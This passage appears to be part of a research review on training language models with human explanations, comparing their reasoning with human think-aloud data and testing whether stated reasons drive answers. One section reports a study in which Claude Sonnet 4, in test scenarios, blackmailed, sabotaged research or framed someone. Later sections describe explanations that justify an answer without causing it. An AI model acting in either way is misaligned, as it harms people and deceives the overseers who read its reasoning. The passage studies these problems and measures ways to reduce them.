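The results on new scenarios have the same problem as the main claim, because all the reported gaps come from models trained on explanations. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues write that Gemini models trained on labels also transferred, which again suggests that explanations weren't essential. Oddly, Gemini had a smaller gap on new scenarios (15.8) than on the ones it had trained on (21.9). Nine separately trained copies answered each new scenario. If the researchers averaged the copies' refusal rates before comparing them with people's, copies that were too strict would have offset copies that were too lenient, shrinking the gap.

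The trained models might simply have learned to refuse less, like Model B in the shop example. To check, the researchers paired each model's rates at the six levels with the human rates in all 720 possible orders and calculated the mean gap for each order. Every order would give the same gap for Model B, but the correct order gave the smallest gap for the trained models, which is good evidence that they responded to how serious the exception was.

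The reported p-value is 0, but with 720 orders, "no higher than about 0.0014" is more accurate. The test also doesn't require refusals to fall by the right amount, so a model that responds too weakly to severity could do well on it. It covers only models trained on explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer them to models trained on labels.

### When only the averages match

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues also compared the explanations. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each scenario, they averaged the lists for all the human explanations and did the same for the model's. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if the averages, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the similarity was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario.

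Cosine similarity with the human average shows very little about individual explanations. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the side the writer takes. If half the people write "It's only a penny", at (10, 3), and half write "She said no more than ten dollars", at (10, −3), their average is (10, 0). A model that always writes "The flour costs more than ten dollars", at (10, 0), would have a similarity of 1 with that average, although nobody gave that explanation. Even the two opposing explanations have a similarity of 0.83 with each other, because they are about the same topic.

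The averages also don't reflect which explanation goes with which decision. A model that refused to buy the flour because "it's only a penny" and bought it because "she said no more than ten dollars" could have the same average as a model that matched each explanation to the right decision.

A more informative test would compare each of the model's explanations with those of people who made the same decision at the same price. It should also measure how similar two people's explanations are, since the model can't be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

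### An earlier study of ethical judgments

Kabir, Sultan and colleagues (2024) had made a similar comparison with older models in *Beyond Labels*. Twelve annotators wrote reasons for calling 5,000 statements ethical or unethical, without help from AI. The researchers trained Llama-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on 4,500 of the statements and tested them on the other 500. Five people then judged whether each response gave a good, human-like reason, and the majority decided.

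| | Untrained | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, accuracy | 36.4% | 62.8% | 89.4% |
| Mistral, accuracy | 45.4% | 47.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama-2, bad responses | 52.0% | 38.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral, bad responses | 35.4% | 18.6% | 12.2% |

Reasons seem to add 27 to 35 points of accuracy, far more than in nearly any other study of human explanations, but the label-only results are suspiciously low. About 58% of the statements in the dataset are ethical, so always answering "ethical" should beat Mistral's 47.4%. Even the much smaller BERT reached 78.6% after training on labels alone.

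Mistral's label-only training evidently failed, which explains most of its apparent gain from training with reasons. Trained with reasons, Llama-2 scored 10.8 points higher than BERT and Mistral scored 3.6 points higher. Even these gaps reflect differences between the models as well as the effect of the reasons.

Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. Untrained Llama-2 scored 12.0% on a two-answer test of whether posts are hate speech, far below chance, probably because the scoring counted unusable responses as wrong. Kabir and colleagues didn't train the models on this test. Llama-2 scored 54.1% on it after training with labels and 78.8% after training with reasons, while Mistral's score rose only from 56.8% to 59.6%.

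The drop in bad responses is what one would expect, since only the models trained on reasons had practised writing them.

### Reasons for good conduct

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic compared training on conduct with training on the reasons for it. They wanted the model to behave well, not to match the spread of human decisions. Claude models wrote the training data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved properly lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice.

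More surprisingly, the researchers got equally good results by training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave reasoned advice. They used 3 million tokens of these conversations, compared with 85 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. Models trained on the advice also behaved better in a broader set of tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their data only partly support this, because the two kinds of examples differed in other ways. To get responses with ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to let humans make the final decision, then removed those instructions before training. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the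 rate of bad conduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the same idea on a much simpler behavior and included a control for content. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose final answers were in a box. They then counted how often it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

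| Training examples | Boxed answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| With "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence produced 62% of the gain without mentioning boxes, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences helped less, with the weakest reaching 21.5%. The content clearly mattered, since only the sentence about boxes made the habit nearly universal. But that sentence states the rule and gives no reason to follow it, so the experiment is a limited test of teaching reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy describe it as a deliberately weak analogue of Anthropic's method.

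### Ten million choices and no explanations

Centaur is the best evidence that decisions alone can teach a model to decide like people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments and rewrote them as text. The data cover about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning. To create Centaur, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this text with a loss that covered only the people's responses, and they did not train it on any explanations.

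Centaur predicted the next choices of people whose data it hadn't seen with an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without Centaur's training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialized models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person actually made. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

The gains also extended to new tasks. Centaur was trained on a game about spaceships and treasure, and it also predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. On logic questions, a subject absent from its training data, its loss was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama.

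A developer with a very large number of human decisions may not need to collect reasons to predict the next decision. Explanations might still help, but nobody has trained a version of Centaur with them, and the collection has none to train on.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) concludes that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their choices, instead of understanding the task. The researchers tested it on four tasks. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with a command always to choose J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. When they left only the sequence of choices, it outperformed those models on two of the four tasks. An earlier preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, made a similar argument.

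The false command is a weaker test than it appears. Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and the record of their earlier choices showed that they weren't always choosing J, so ignoring the command was the best way to predict them. Centaur also did significantly worse without the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. The result with bare choices is harder to dismiss because it shows how much a model can predict without any information about the task.

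Another criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone playing two slot machines chooses the left one ten times and then the right one ten times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 18 of the last 19 choices, but a player who always followed it would never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play whole games based on its own earlier choices. In one game, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched, although it had been better than Llama at predicting the next choice. The choices they had to predict came from a standard learning model, not from people. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

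Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, with better results. In a gambling task where players have either one or six free choices, Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that on the same task, Centaur didn't reproduce the effect the task was designed to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. A model can therefore match people's total score while playing differently, so tests against human decisions should check for known effects as well as totals.

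Some critics object to treating a good fit as an account of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) finds Centaur's success unsurprising, since models of this type are good at finding statistical regularities in any large dataset, and suggests using it for practical predictions in areas such as medicine and disaster response. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results. They tested other language models on one of Centaur's main tasks, giving them no training on it and only a description of how it works. These models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference.

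## Comparing the course of reasoning in people and models

Different methods can produce the same choices, so psychologists often can't tell from choices alone which method a person used. What the person says while deciding can narrow the possibilities.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, measured how much think-aloud transcripts help a language model account for people's choices. Their 72 participants thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to account for each person's choices, working from the choices alone in one condition and from both choices and transcripts in the other. The researchers scored each program on ten choices that the language model hadn't been given. Programs written with the transcripts scored better for 59.7% of the participants, and the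 average improvement was statistically significant.

For 69.4% of participants, the best-scoring program was also of a different kind when the language model had the transcripts. Some programs compute a value for each gamble and compare the two, others first reweigh the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble, and others apply if-then rules. Xie and colleagues conclude that think-aloud data can identify mechanisms that choices can't. The 69.4% is hard to interpret because the search involves chance, so a second search on the choices alone might also have found a different kind of program. The better scores on unseen choices are firmer evidence that the transcripts add information, though the language model had only nine choices per person to learn from. With hundreds of choices, the transcripts might add less.

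### Making speech and text comparable

Researchers can also use think-aloud records as the standard for judging a model's reasoning traces. The person and the model must solve the same problems, because reasoning about arithmetic differs from reasoning about a quarrel. Researchers then divide both texts into steps, code each step by its function, and compare which codes occur and in what order. The table applies this method to the baker's eggs problem, using the earlier think-aloud record and an invented model trace.

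| Step | Person | Code | Model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Twelve dollars, okay." | Read | "I need the number of whole eggs." | Plan |
| 2 | "Three eights, twenty-four," | Calculate | "The price doesn't matter." | Analyze |
| 3 | "so yeah, she can..." | Answer | "3 × 8 = 24." | Calculate |
| 4 | "oh, five broke." | Read | "24 − 5 = 19." | Calculate |
| 5 | "Nineteen." | Calculate | "Check: 19 + 5 = 24." | Check |
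| 6 | "No, then." | Answer | "19 is less than 20, so no." | Answer |

The person and the model each use two of their six steps to calculate, but only the model's reasoning includes planning and checking. The order of the person's steps shows that they answered too early, went back to the question and changed their mind.

The coding is less certain than it looks in the table. "Oh, five broke" could count as reading or as checking, so two coders should label a sample independently and report how well they agree. A longer text can contain more kinds of step, so the counts need adjusting for length. The person never said that 19 is less than 20, but people leave practised steps unspoken, as Ericsson and Simon conceded, so a step missing from the record may still have happened.

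### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, made what they call the first large-scale comparison of this kind. They revised the paper in November 2026, and the figures here come from that version. Their coding scheme has 28 elements, which they drew from research in cognitive science:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
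|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence (no contradictions) |
| Control of one's own reasoning | 5 | Self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do), goal management, evaluation (judging whether the approach is working) |
| Ways of organizing knowledge | 7 | Sequential, causal or spatial organization |
| Operations | 12 | Selective attention (picking out relevant details), forward chaining (working from known facts toward the goal), verification (checking a step), backtracking |

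The main collection has 192,212 traces. Sixteen text models each solved 10,597 problems, and an audio model solved 4,660. The other 18,000 traces are curated solutions to image problems. The researchers count this set as an eighteenth model, although the solutions came from several sources, including existing datasets and templates that two commercial models refined.

For the comparison with people, the researchers wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise. Ten are word problems, ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases with competing interests. They recruited 240 people online, who each solved between 1 and 13 of the problems aloud, and software transcribed the recordings. The researchers excluded 19 transcripts that contained no reasoning, which left 1,346. Fifteen of the text models solved each problem once, which gave 450 traces.

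GPT-4.1 coded everything. For each element, it had a definition, a list of typical signs, examples and a scoring rule. It marked the passages that showed the element and gave the whole record a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The model traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326, so the researchers adjusted each score:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words in the record)

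The median length of all the records was 368 words. A score of 2 stays the same in a record of that length and becomes 1.79 in one twice as long.

The reliability of this coding is uncertain. Two people scored pilot records from 18 participants, and the researchers used the lower of their scores as a reference while they revised GPT-4.1's instructions. But the paper doesn't report how well GPT-4.1 agreed with the two people, or how well those two agreed with each other. Its only agreement figure, a moderate 0.593, is for a separate task, coding research papers. With 28 categories, some as close as "evaluation" and "verification", small differences between people and models could be coding errors.

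### Coherent when wrong

Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces, and 25 of the 28 were more frequent there, even after the adjustment for length. Sequential organization was 67% more frequent in the traces. People showed 22% more context awareness and 8% more self-awareness. One problem described a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant said this hurt because "timely texting is important to me". A small model, Olmo-3-7B, reached the same diagnosis, a mismatch in communication styles, but worked through it step by step like an outside observer.

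To compare successful and failed reasoning, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each answer against a reference answer. An answer counted as correct if a majority of five votes found it at least as good. For problems without a checkable answer, the reference was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this standard, 507 of the human records were correct, 836 were incorrect and 3 were unclear. The reported averages imply that about 80% of the model traces were correct. These are the adjusted scores for five of the elements:

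| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Reasoning that went wrong was much less coherent in people but only slightly less coherent in models. The researchers warn that this hides failures from anyone reading a model's trace. The models' verification score may be a better warning sign, since in the table it was about three quarters lower in wrong traces than in right ones, though there were only about 90 wrong traces.

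People who answered incorrectly also devoted more of their reasoning to comments about themselves, such as not being good at this type of problem. The share of these self-awareness comments was 4.5 percentage points larger than in correct records. But the self-awareness score was only slightly higher (0.88 against 0.82), so the share was larger mostly because other elements were rarer.

The method may explain part of the gap in coherence between people's right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 both scored the coherence of each record and judged its answer, so someone who rambled toward a sensible answer could get a low coherence score and also be judged wrong. The comparison also pools all three kinds of problem. People were less coherent on the open-ended cases than on the word problems, and if they were also judged wrong more often on those cases, the kind of problem would explain some of the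 gap.

People and models also differed in how their reasoning changed with the type of problem. The models' verification score was 0.76 lower on open-ended cases than on word problems, while the human score was only 0.16 lower. Goal management was 0.38 lower in models and 0.08 higher in people. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work from training that rewards verifiable answers, and therefore check less when they have nothing to recompute. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require traces from the same model before and after such training.

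### The graph of steps

To study the order of elements in each record, the researchers turned the record into a graph. Each element is a point, linked to the others according to its marked passages. If two passages cover nearly the same text, their elements are "parallel". If one passage lies mostly inside another, the element with the larger passage "contains" the other. Otherwise, each element links to the next.

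They then summarized many graphs as a single path of up to seven elements. For the typical path, they started with the element that most often came first and kept following the most frequent link to a new element. For the successful path, they chose the start and the links by their association with correct answers:

association = log[p(element and correct) / (p(element) × p(correct))] / −log p(element and correct)

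Suppose 50 of 100 traces are correct, 40 show selective attention, and 30 are in both groups. The association is log(0.3 / 0.2) / −log(0.3), or 0.34. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they always occurred together.

In the main collection, forward chaining was the most common opening, starting 36% of the traces on algorithmic problems, such as solving an equation, and 45% of those on diagnosis problems. The successful paths for both kinds of problem began with selective attention. The researchers conclude that models often start building a solution before identifying the problem.

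The difference between people and models is less clear on the 30 shared problems. On the open-ended cases, the typical human and model paths both begin with logical coherence, which is more a property of a text than a reasoning step. Selective attention comes second in the human path and third in the model path. On word problems, even the successful paths of both groups begin with forward chaining, so starting to calculate at once isn't always a mistake. These paths are also composites, and it may be that no single person or model followed one from start to finish.

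### Giving models a path to follow

Li and colleagues also tested whether the successful paths could help models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the path for each kind of problem into written instructions. For a dilemma, these tell the model to pick out the values in conflict, then build up possible ways to resolve it, then check that the resolution is consistent. The researchers put the instructions in front of 50 problems of each of 11 kinds and compared the answers with those the models gave without them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

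| Models, grouped by usual accuracy | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |

The strongest models gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which have no fixed procedure or single right answer. The researchers take this as evidence that capable models have useful abilities they don't apply on their own. Having to follow a plan may hurt weaker models more than it helps them.

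The gain on dilemmas is harder to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems without a checkable answer, so the instructions may have made the responses more like Claude's. This can't explain the 5.9-point gain on well-structured problems with known answers. But any careful advice might have helped, and the instructions for dilemmas are 1,215 words long. A control with the same elements in a random order would show whether their order matters.

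The paths also came from model traces, not human records. The successful human and model paths share five of their seven elements, so the experiment may have made the models reason more like people as well, though that wasn't its aim.

### Episodes in mathematical traces

A coding scheme with fewer categories is easier to apply consistently. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, exploring, implementing and verifying. A later version added monitoring, for remarks about how the work is going. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth episode for the final answer and applied the scheme to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 problems.

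They also checked the coding against 7,067 sentences that people had labelled by hand. GPT-5's labels matched for 86% of them (kappa = 0.83), and GPT-5 then coded the full set. The table shows the percentage of text in four of the episodes for four of the models.

| Model | Analyze | Explore | Implement | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 13.0 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 25.6 | 11.6 | 36.9 | 10.5 |
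| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 9.2 | 36.4 | 10.2 |
| Small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 26.9 | 13.2 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

The traces of reasoning models also follow a common course. Reading, analyzing and planning are most frequent at the start, implementing peaks in the middle, and verifying increases toward the end. After exploring an idea, models were more likely to review their progress or analyze the problem again in traces that reached the right answer, whereas in traces that got it wrong they were more likely to continue calculating or end there.

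The study coded no human records, so it doesn't show that people divide their work the same way. Schoenfeld's categories came from human problem solving, but almost any solution to a mathematics problem would fit them.

### Imitating students

A model may also fail to reproduce human speech when asked to. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The model saw only the previous remark in the simple version, and also the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback in the extended version.

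After a student said "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 wrote out a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. After "Let's get the second hint", it explained how to solve the problem without the hint. The average cosine similarity between its remarks and the students' was 0.16 in the simple version and 0.19 in the extended one. These numbers are low, but hard to judge without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step.

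Another comparison, of how closely each remark followed from what came before, doesn't have this weakness. GPT-4.1's remarks were closer to the preceding context than the students' were, by 0.22 in the simple version and 0.44 in the extended one. More information about the student's situation made the imitation less like a student in this respect.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They completed about 36% of the steps correctly, while its average prediction was 69% in the simple version and 83% in the extended one. Its predictions barely distinguished the steps they got right from the ones they got wrong. An open model, WizardLM-2-7B, overestimated the students in the same way.

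Borchers and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from polished, expert solutions. They kept their instructions short on purpose, so better instructions or a few real transcripts might have produced shorter, less tidy remarks. They expect that faithful imitation will probably require fine-tuning on authentic think-aloud data, which they didn't try.

### Trace length and solution time

A model's reasoning can sound human without working like human reasoning, so some researchers ignore the wording and measure effort. They compare how long people take to answer with the number of tokens in the model's reasoning trace. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models write more on the problems that take people longer.

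*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with the time people took on seven reasoning tasks. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, so trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human time (0.57² is 0.32). Across the averages for the seven tasks, the correlation was 0.97, but this figure rests on only seven points, and many crude measures of how much work a task involves might correlate nearly as well with human time.

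Long questions take people longer to read, so Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length. He gave 120 people the beginnings and endings of very short stories and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. Question length alone correlated at 0.67 with the time people took. With question length held constant, the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning trace and human time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

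It was still 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it's unclear whether training a model to reason brings its effort closer to people's.

People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. People were right on 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and on 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur sees this as a sign that the models are reasoning about the stories. But 47.8% is close to the 50% that people would get by guessing, so the official answers to some of the items DeepSeek-R1 got wrong may be doubtful.

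Hu and Wang used arithmetic for a finer test, comparing easier and harder versions of sums, such as adding two numbers or three. Two models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is unsurprising for longer sums, because there is more to write down. Carrying is a better test because it makes a sum harder without making it longer. It slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's traces followed the same pattern.

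They also varied the models' reasoning effort setting, and the match with human times stayed almost the same. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the setting barely changed the length of the traces and so couldn't be expected to affect the match.

The link between trace length and human response time doesn't hold for every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented words and found no general correspondence between the two, although OpenAI's o4-mini did write more on items that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which studied decisions about moderating online content, notes that such correlations don't establish any connection between human and AI algorithms. Even a strong correlation could arise from different methods, since a pupil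 who adds in columns and a model that counts up one by one would both take longer over 47 + 38 than over 4 + 3.

### Predicting brain recordings

Another measure that avoids the model's words compares its internal activity with a person's brain activity. The person reads a text in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The model processes the same text, and researchers record its internal activity as a list of numbers. They then fit a formula that predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of those numbers, and test it on text they held back:

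brain alignment of a voxel = correlation between predicted and recorded activity

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) review 25 studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 22 of which use this approach. They describe one serious objection to it, which is that larger models have more internal numbers, making it easier to fit a formula to anything. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

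Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether a model needs this alignment. They used BERT, a small GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, with recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They trained each model with two losses at once:

total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

The language loss kept the model good at predicting words. The brain loss trained an added component to predict the recordings from the model's internal activity, while a reversed training signal trained the rest of the model to make that prediction fail. This produced a "brain-misaligned" model. For comparison, the researchers trained "brain-preserving" models in the same way but with shuffled recordings, so the training had no real relationship to remove.

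They then tested both on more than 200 datasets about grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The brain-preserving models did better overall, although no single area of language, including reasoning, showed a significant difference once the researchers averaged across models and recordings. The effect was weakest for GPT-2. Models trained to better predict the recordings beat the brain-preserving ones in every setting, but in some settings the original models, without this training, outperformed them.

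Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for competence in language. A more modest reading is that the brain responds to grammar and meaning during reading, so removing the parts of a model's internal activity that predict this response also removes information about grammar and meaning. The tests would detect that loss directly, because each trains a small classifier to read such information from that activity.

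The study reveals little about the course of reasoning because its participants were reading, not solving problems. Arthur cites evidence that reasoning relies on a different brain network from language, and that people who have lost much of their language through brain damage can still reason logically. Comparing reasoning in people and models would require recordings of people solving problems and of a model's activity as it solves the same ones.

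### What training changes

None of these studies trains one model on human explanations and a matched model on labels alone, then compares the course of each model's reasoning with that of people. Most use existing models without training them further, so they can't show whether training on explanations makes the course of a model's reasoning more human.

The closest evidence comes from training on traces from other models. Hu and Wang report an earlier result by Yueqing Hu and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with students trained to copy their traces. The average correlation between trace length and the time people took fell from 0.64 for the teachers to 0.34 for the students. But in the study of Schoenfeld's episodes, the small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs divided its text among the episodes much as its teacher did. A student model can apparently learn the form of its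 teacher's reasoning without learning how much reasoning each problem needs. Student models are usually smaller than their teachers, which may account for part of the drop, and the two studies used different tasks.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Meek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on either moral reasoning data or brain recordings. Neither method consistently improved the models' alignment with brain activity or their performance on the task.

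A developer could use the Game of 24 records for a direct experiment, training one copy of a model on the answers alone, a second on the human records, and a third on the same records swapped between problems. All three would then solve new problems that people had also solved aloud, and a program could compare their searches with the human ones. The copy trained on swapped records might still learn people's general habits, such as neglecting division, but it would have much more trouble learning which sets of numbers mislead people.

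## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer

Suppose a model trains on many questions like the baker's, and the answer is "no" whenever something breaks. The model can learn to answer "no" when it sees the word "break". If it also trains on people's explanations, it will learn to add something like "She only has 19 whole eggs left, which is one too few." That explanation is correct and sounds human, but the model would also have answered "no" if only one egg had broken.

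Training a model on human explanations does little to ensure that its stated reasons drive its answer, whether the explanation comes before or after the label. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. A model can reach "no" by the second route and still write an explanation that supports "no" before it prints the answer.

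Human explanations add a further difficulty because people explain the correct label, while a model should explain the answer it gave, even if that answer is wrong. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that if the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that supports A will look more like the human one than an explanation of what the model did would.

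Four kinds of test can help to detect the problem. Here they are for the baker's question, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Shows a reader only the explanation and asks which answer it supports |
| Simulatability | Asks an observer to predict the model's answer, with and without the explanation |
| Trace editing | Changes "19" to "21" in the model's trace and checks whether the answer becomes "yes" |
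| Input change | Changes the number of broken eggs from 5 to 1 and checks whether the answer becomes "yes" |

The model that responds to "break" would pass the first test, and only the last is sure to expose it.

### Agreement between reason and answer

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) measured agreement between the stated reasons and the answers of four small models that process both images and text. The models judged whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". People supplied the labels, and larger models wrote the training reasons after seeing those labels. GPT-5 then read each trained model's reason without the image and decided which answer the reason supported.

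Before training, the models' reasons agreed with their answers in 90.3% of cases. The figure was 91.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and 99.1% after training on written reasons.

We would expect the gain, because the larger models had written every reason to fit its label. It also does little to help users spot wrong answers. After training on written reasons, 74% to 81% of the models' wrong answers came with a reason that agreed with the answer and described the image acceptably, about the same share as for right answers.

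In an earlier study, *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) found perfect agreement between models' answers and their explanations. They trained five models to imitate simple classifiers, such as a decision tree that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. A program generated the training explanations. Each model gave its answer and its explanation in separate outputs that could not influence each other.

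On the decision tree, the two outputs gave the same class only 44% to 51% of the time, about chance level. The researchers then had the models write a short trace first, so that both outputs could depend on it. Agreement rose to between 99.5% and 100%, although only 72% to 88% of the answers were right.

Copying explains how the answers and explanations can agree perfectly even when some answers are wrong. The trace lists the result of each decision and ends with the class, so the answer and the explanation can both take the class from it. Cahlik and colleagues confirmed this by randomly flipping decisions in one model's traces, and almost all the changes appeared in both the explanations and the answers.

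The answers therefore depended on the trace. But the researchers flipped both the final class and the steps before it, so the answers may have depended only on the final class. Agreement also can't show how the model arrived at the trace.

### Predicting the model's answer

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers. Researchers call this property simulatability. The observer can be a person or another model, and must predict the answer the model gave, even if that answer was wrong.

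The observer's accuracy is misleading by itself for two reasons. Many answers are easy to guess from the question, and many explanations give the answer away, as most of the human ones in CoS-E and e-SNLI do. Hase and colleagues correct for both problems with a measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS. They first check whether the observer can name the answer from the explanation alone, without the question, and split the examples accordingly. They then calculate the effect of the explanation in each group and average the two:

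effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

LAS = (effect when the explanation reveals the answer + effect when it doesn't) / 2

In this invented example, an observer predicts 100 of a model's answers:

| | Examples | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation reveals the answer | 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | +20 points |
| Explanation doesn't reveal it | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |
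| All | 100 | 74 (74%) | 88 (88%) | +14 points |

The explanations seem to help by 14 points, but LAS is (20 − 10) / 2, or 5 points, because the explanations that don't give the answer away mislead the observer. LAS weights explanations that give the answer away and those that don't equally, so that the larger group doesn't dominate, but this makes the result unreliable if one group is very small.

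Hase and colleagues used this measure on T5, an older language model, after training it on human explanations in four ways. A second T5 acted as the observer. The results on e-SNLI below include BLEU, a standard score for how many phrases a text shares with a human-written one.

| Source of the explanations | BLEU | Observer's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Model explains from the question alone, answers separately | 19.5 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
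| Model answers, then explains its answer | 19.4 | 99.97% | 4.3 |
| Model explains, then a second model answers | 20.0 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| Model explains every possible answer, then a second model chooses | 20.9 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

All four kinds of model explanation resembled human text about equally, but their LAS ranged from −15.8 to 6.7. Training on human explanations evidently made them sound similar without making them equally informative about the models' answers. The two highest model scores have margins of error above 4 points, so they may not differ from the human score or from each other.

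The third row also shows that simulatability can't detect whether an explanation caused the answer. That model answered before explaining, so its explanations can't have caused its answers, but its explanations scored as well as people's. A good justification can help an observer predict an answer whether or not the model used it.

Human ratings of the explanations would have been a poor substitute for LAS. In the same study, workers' ratings had no clear relationship with it, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

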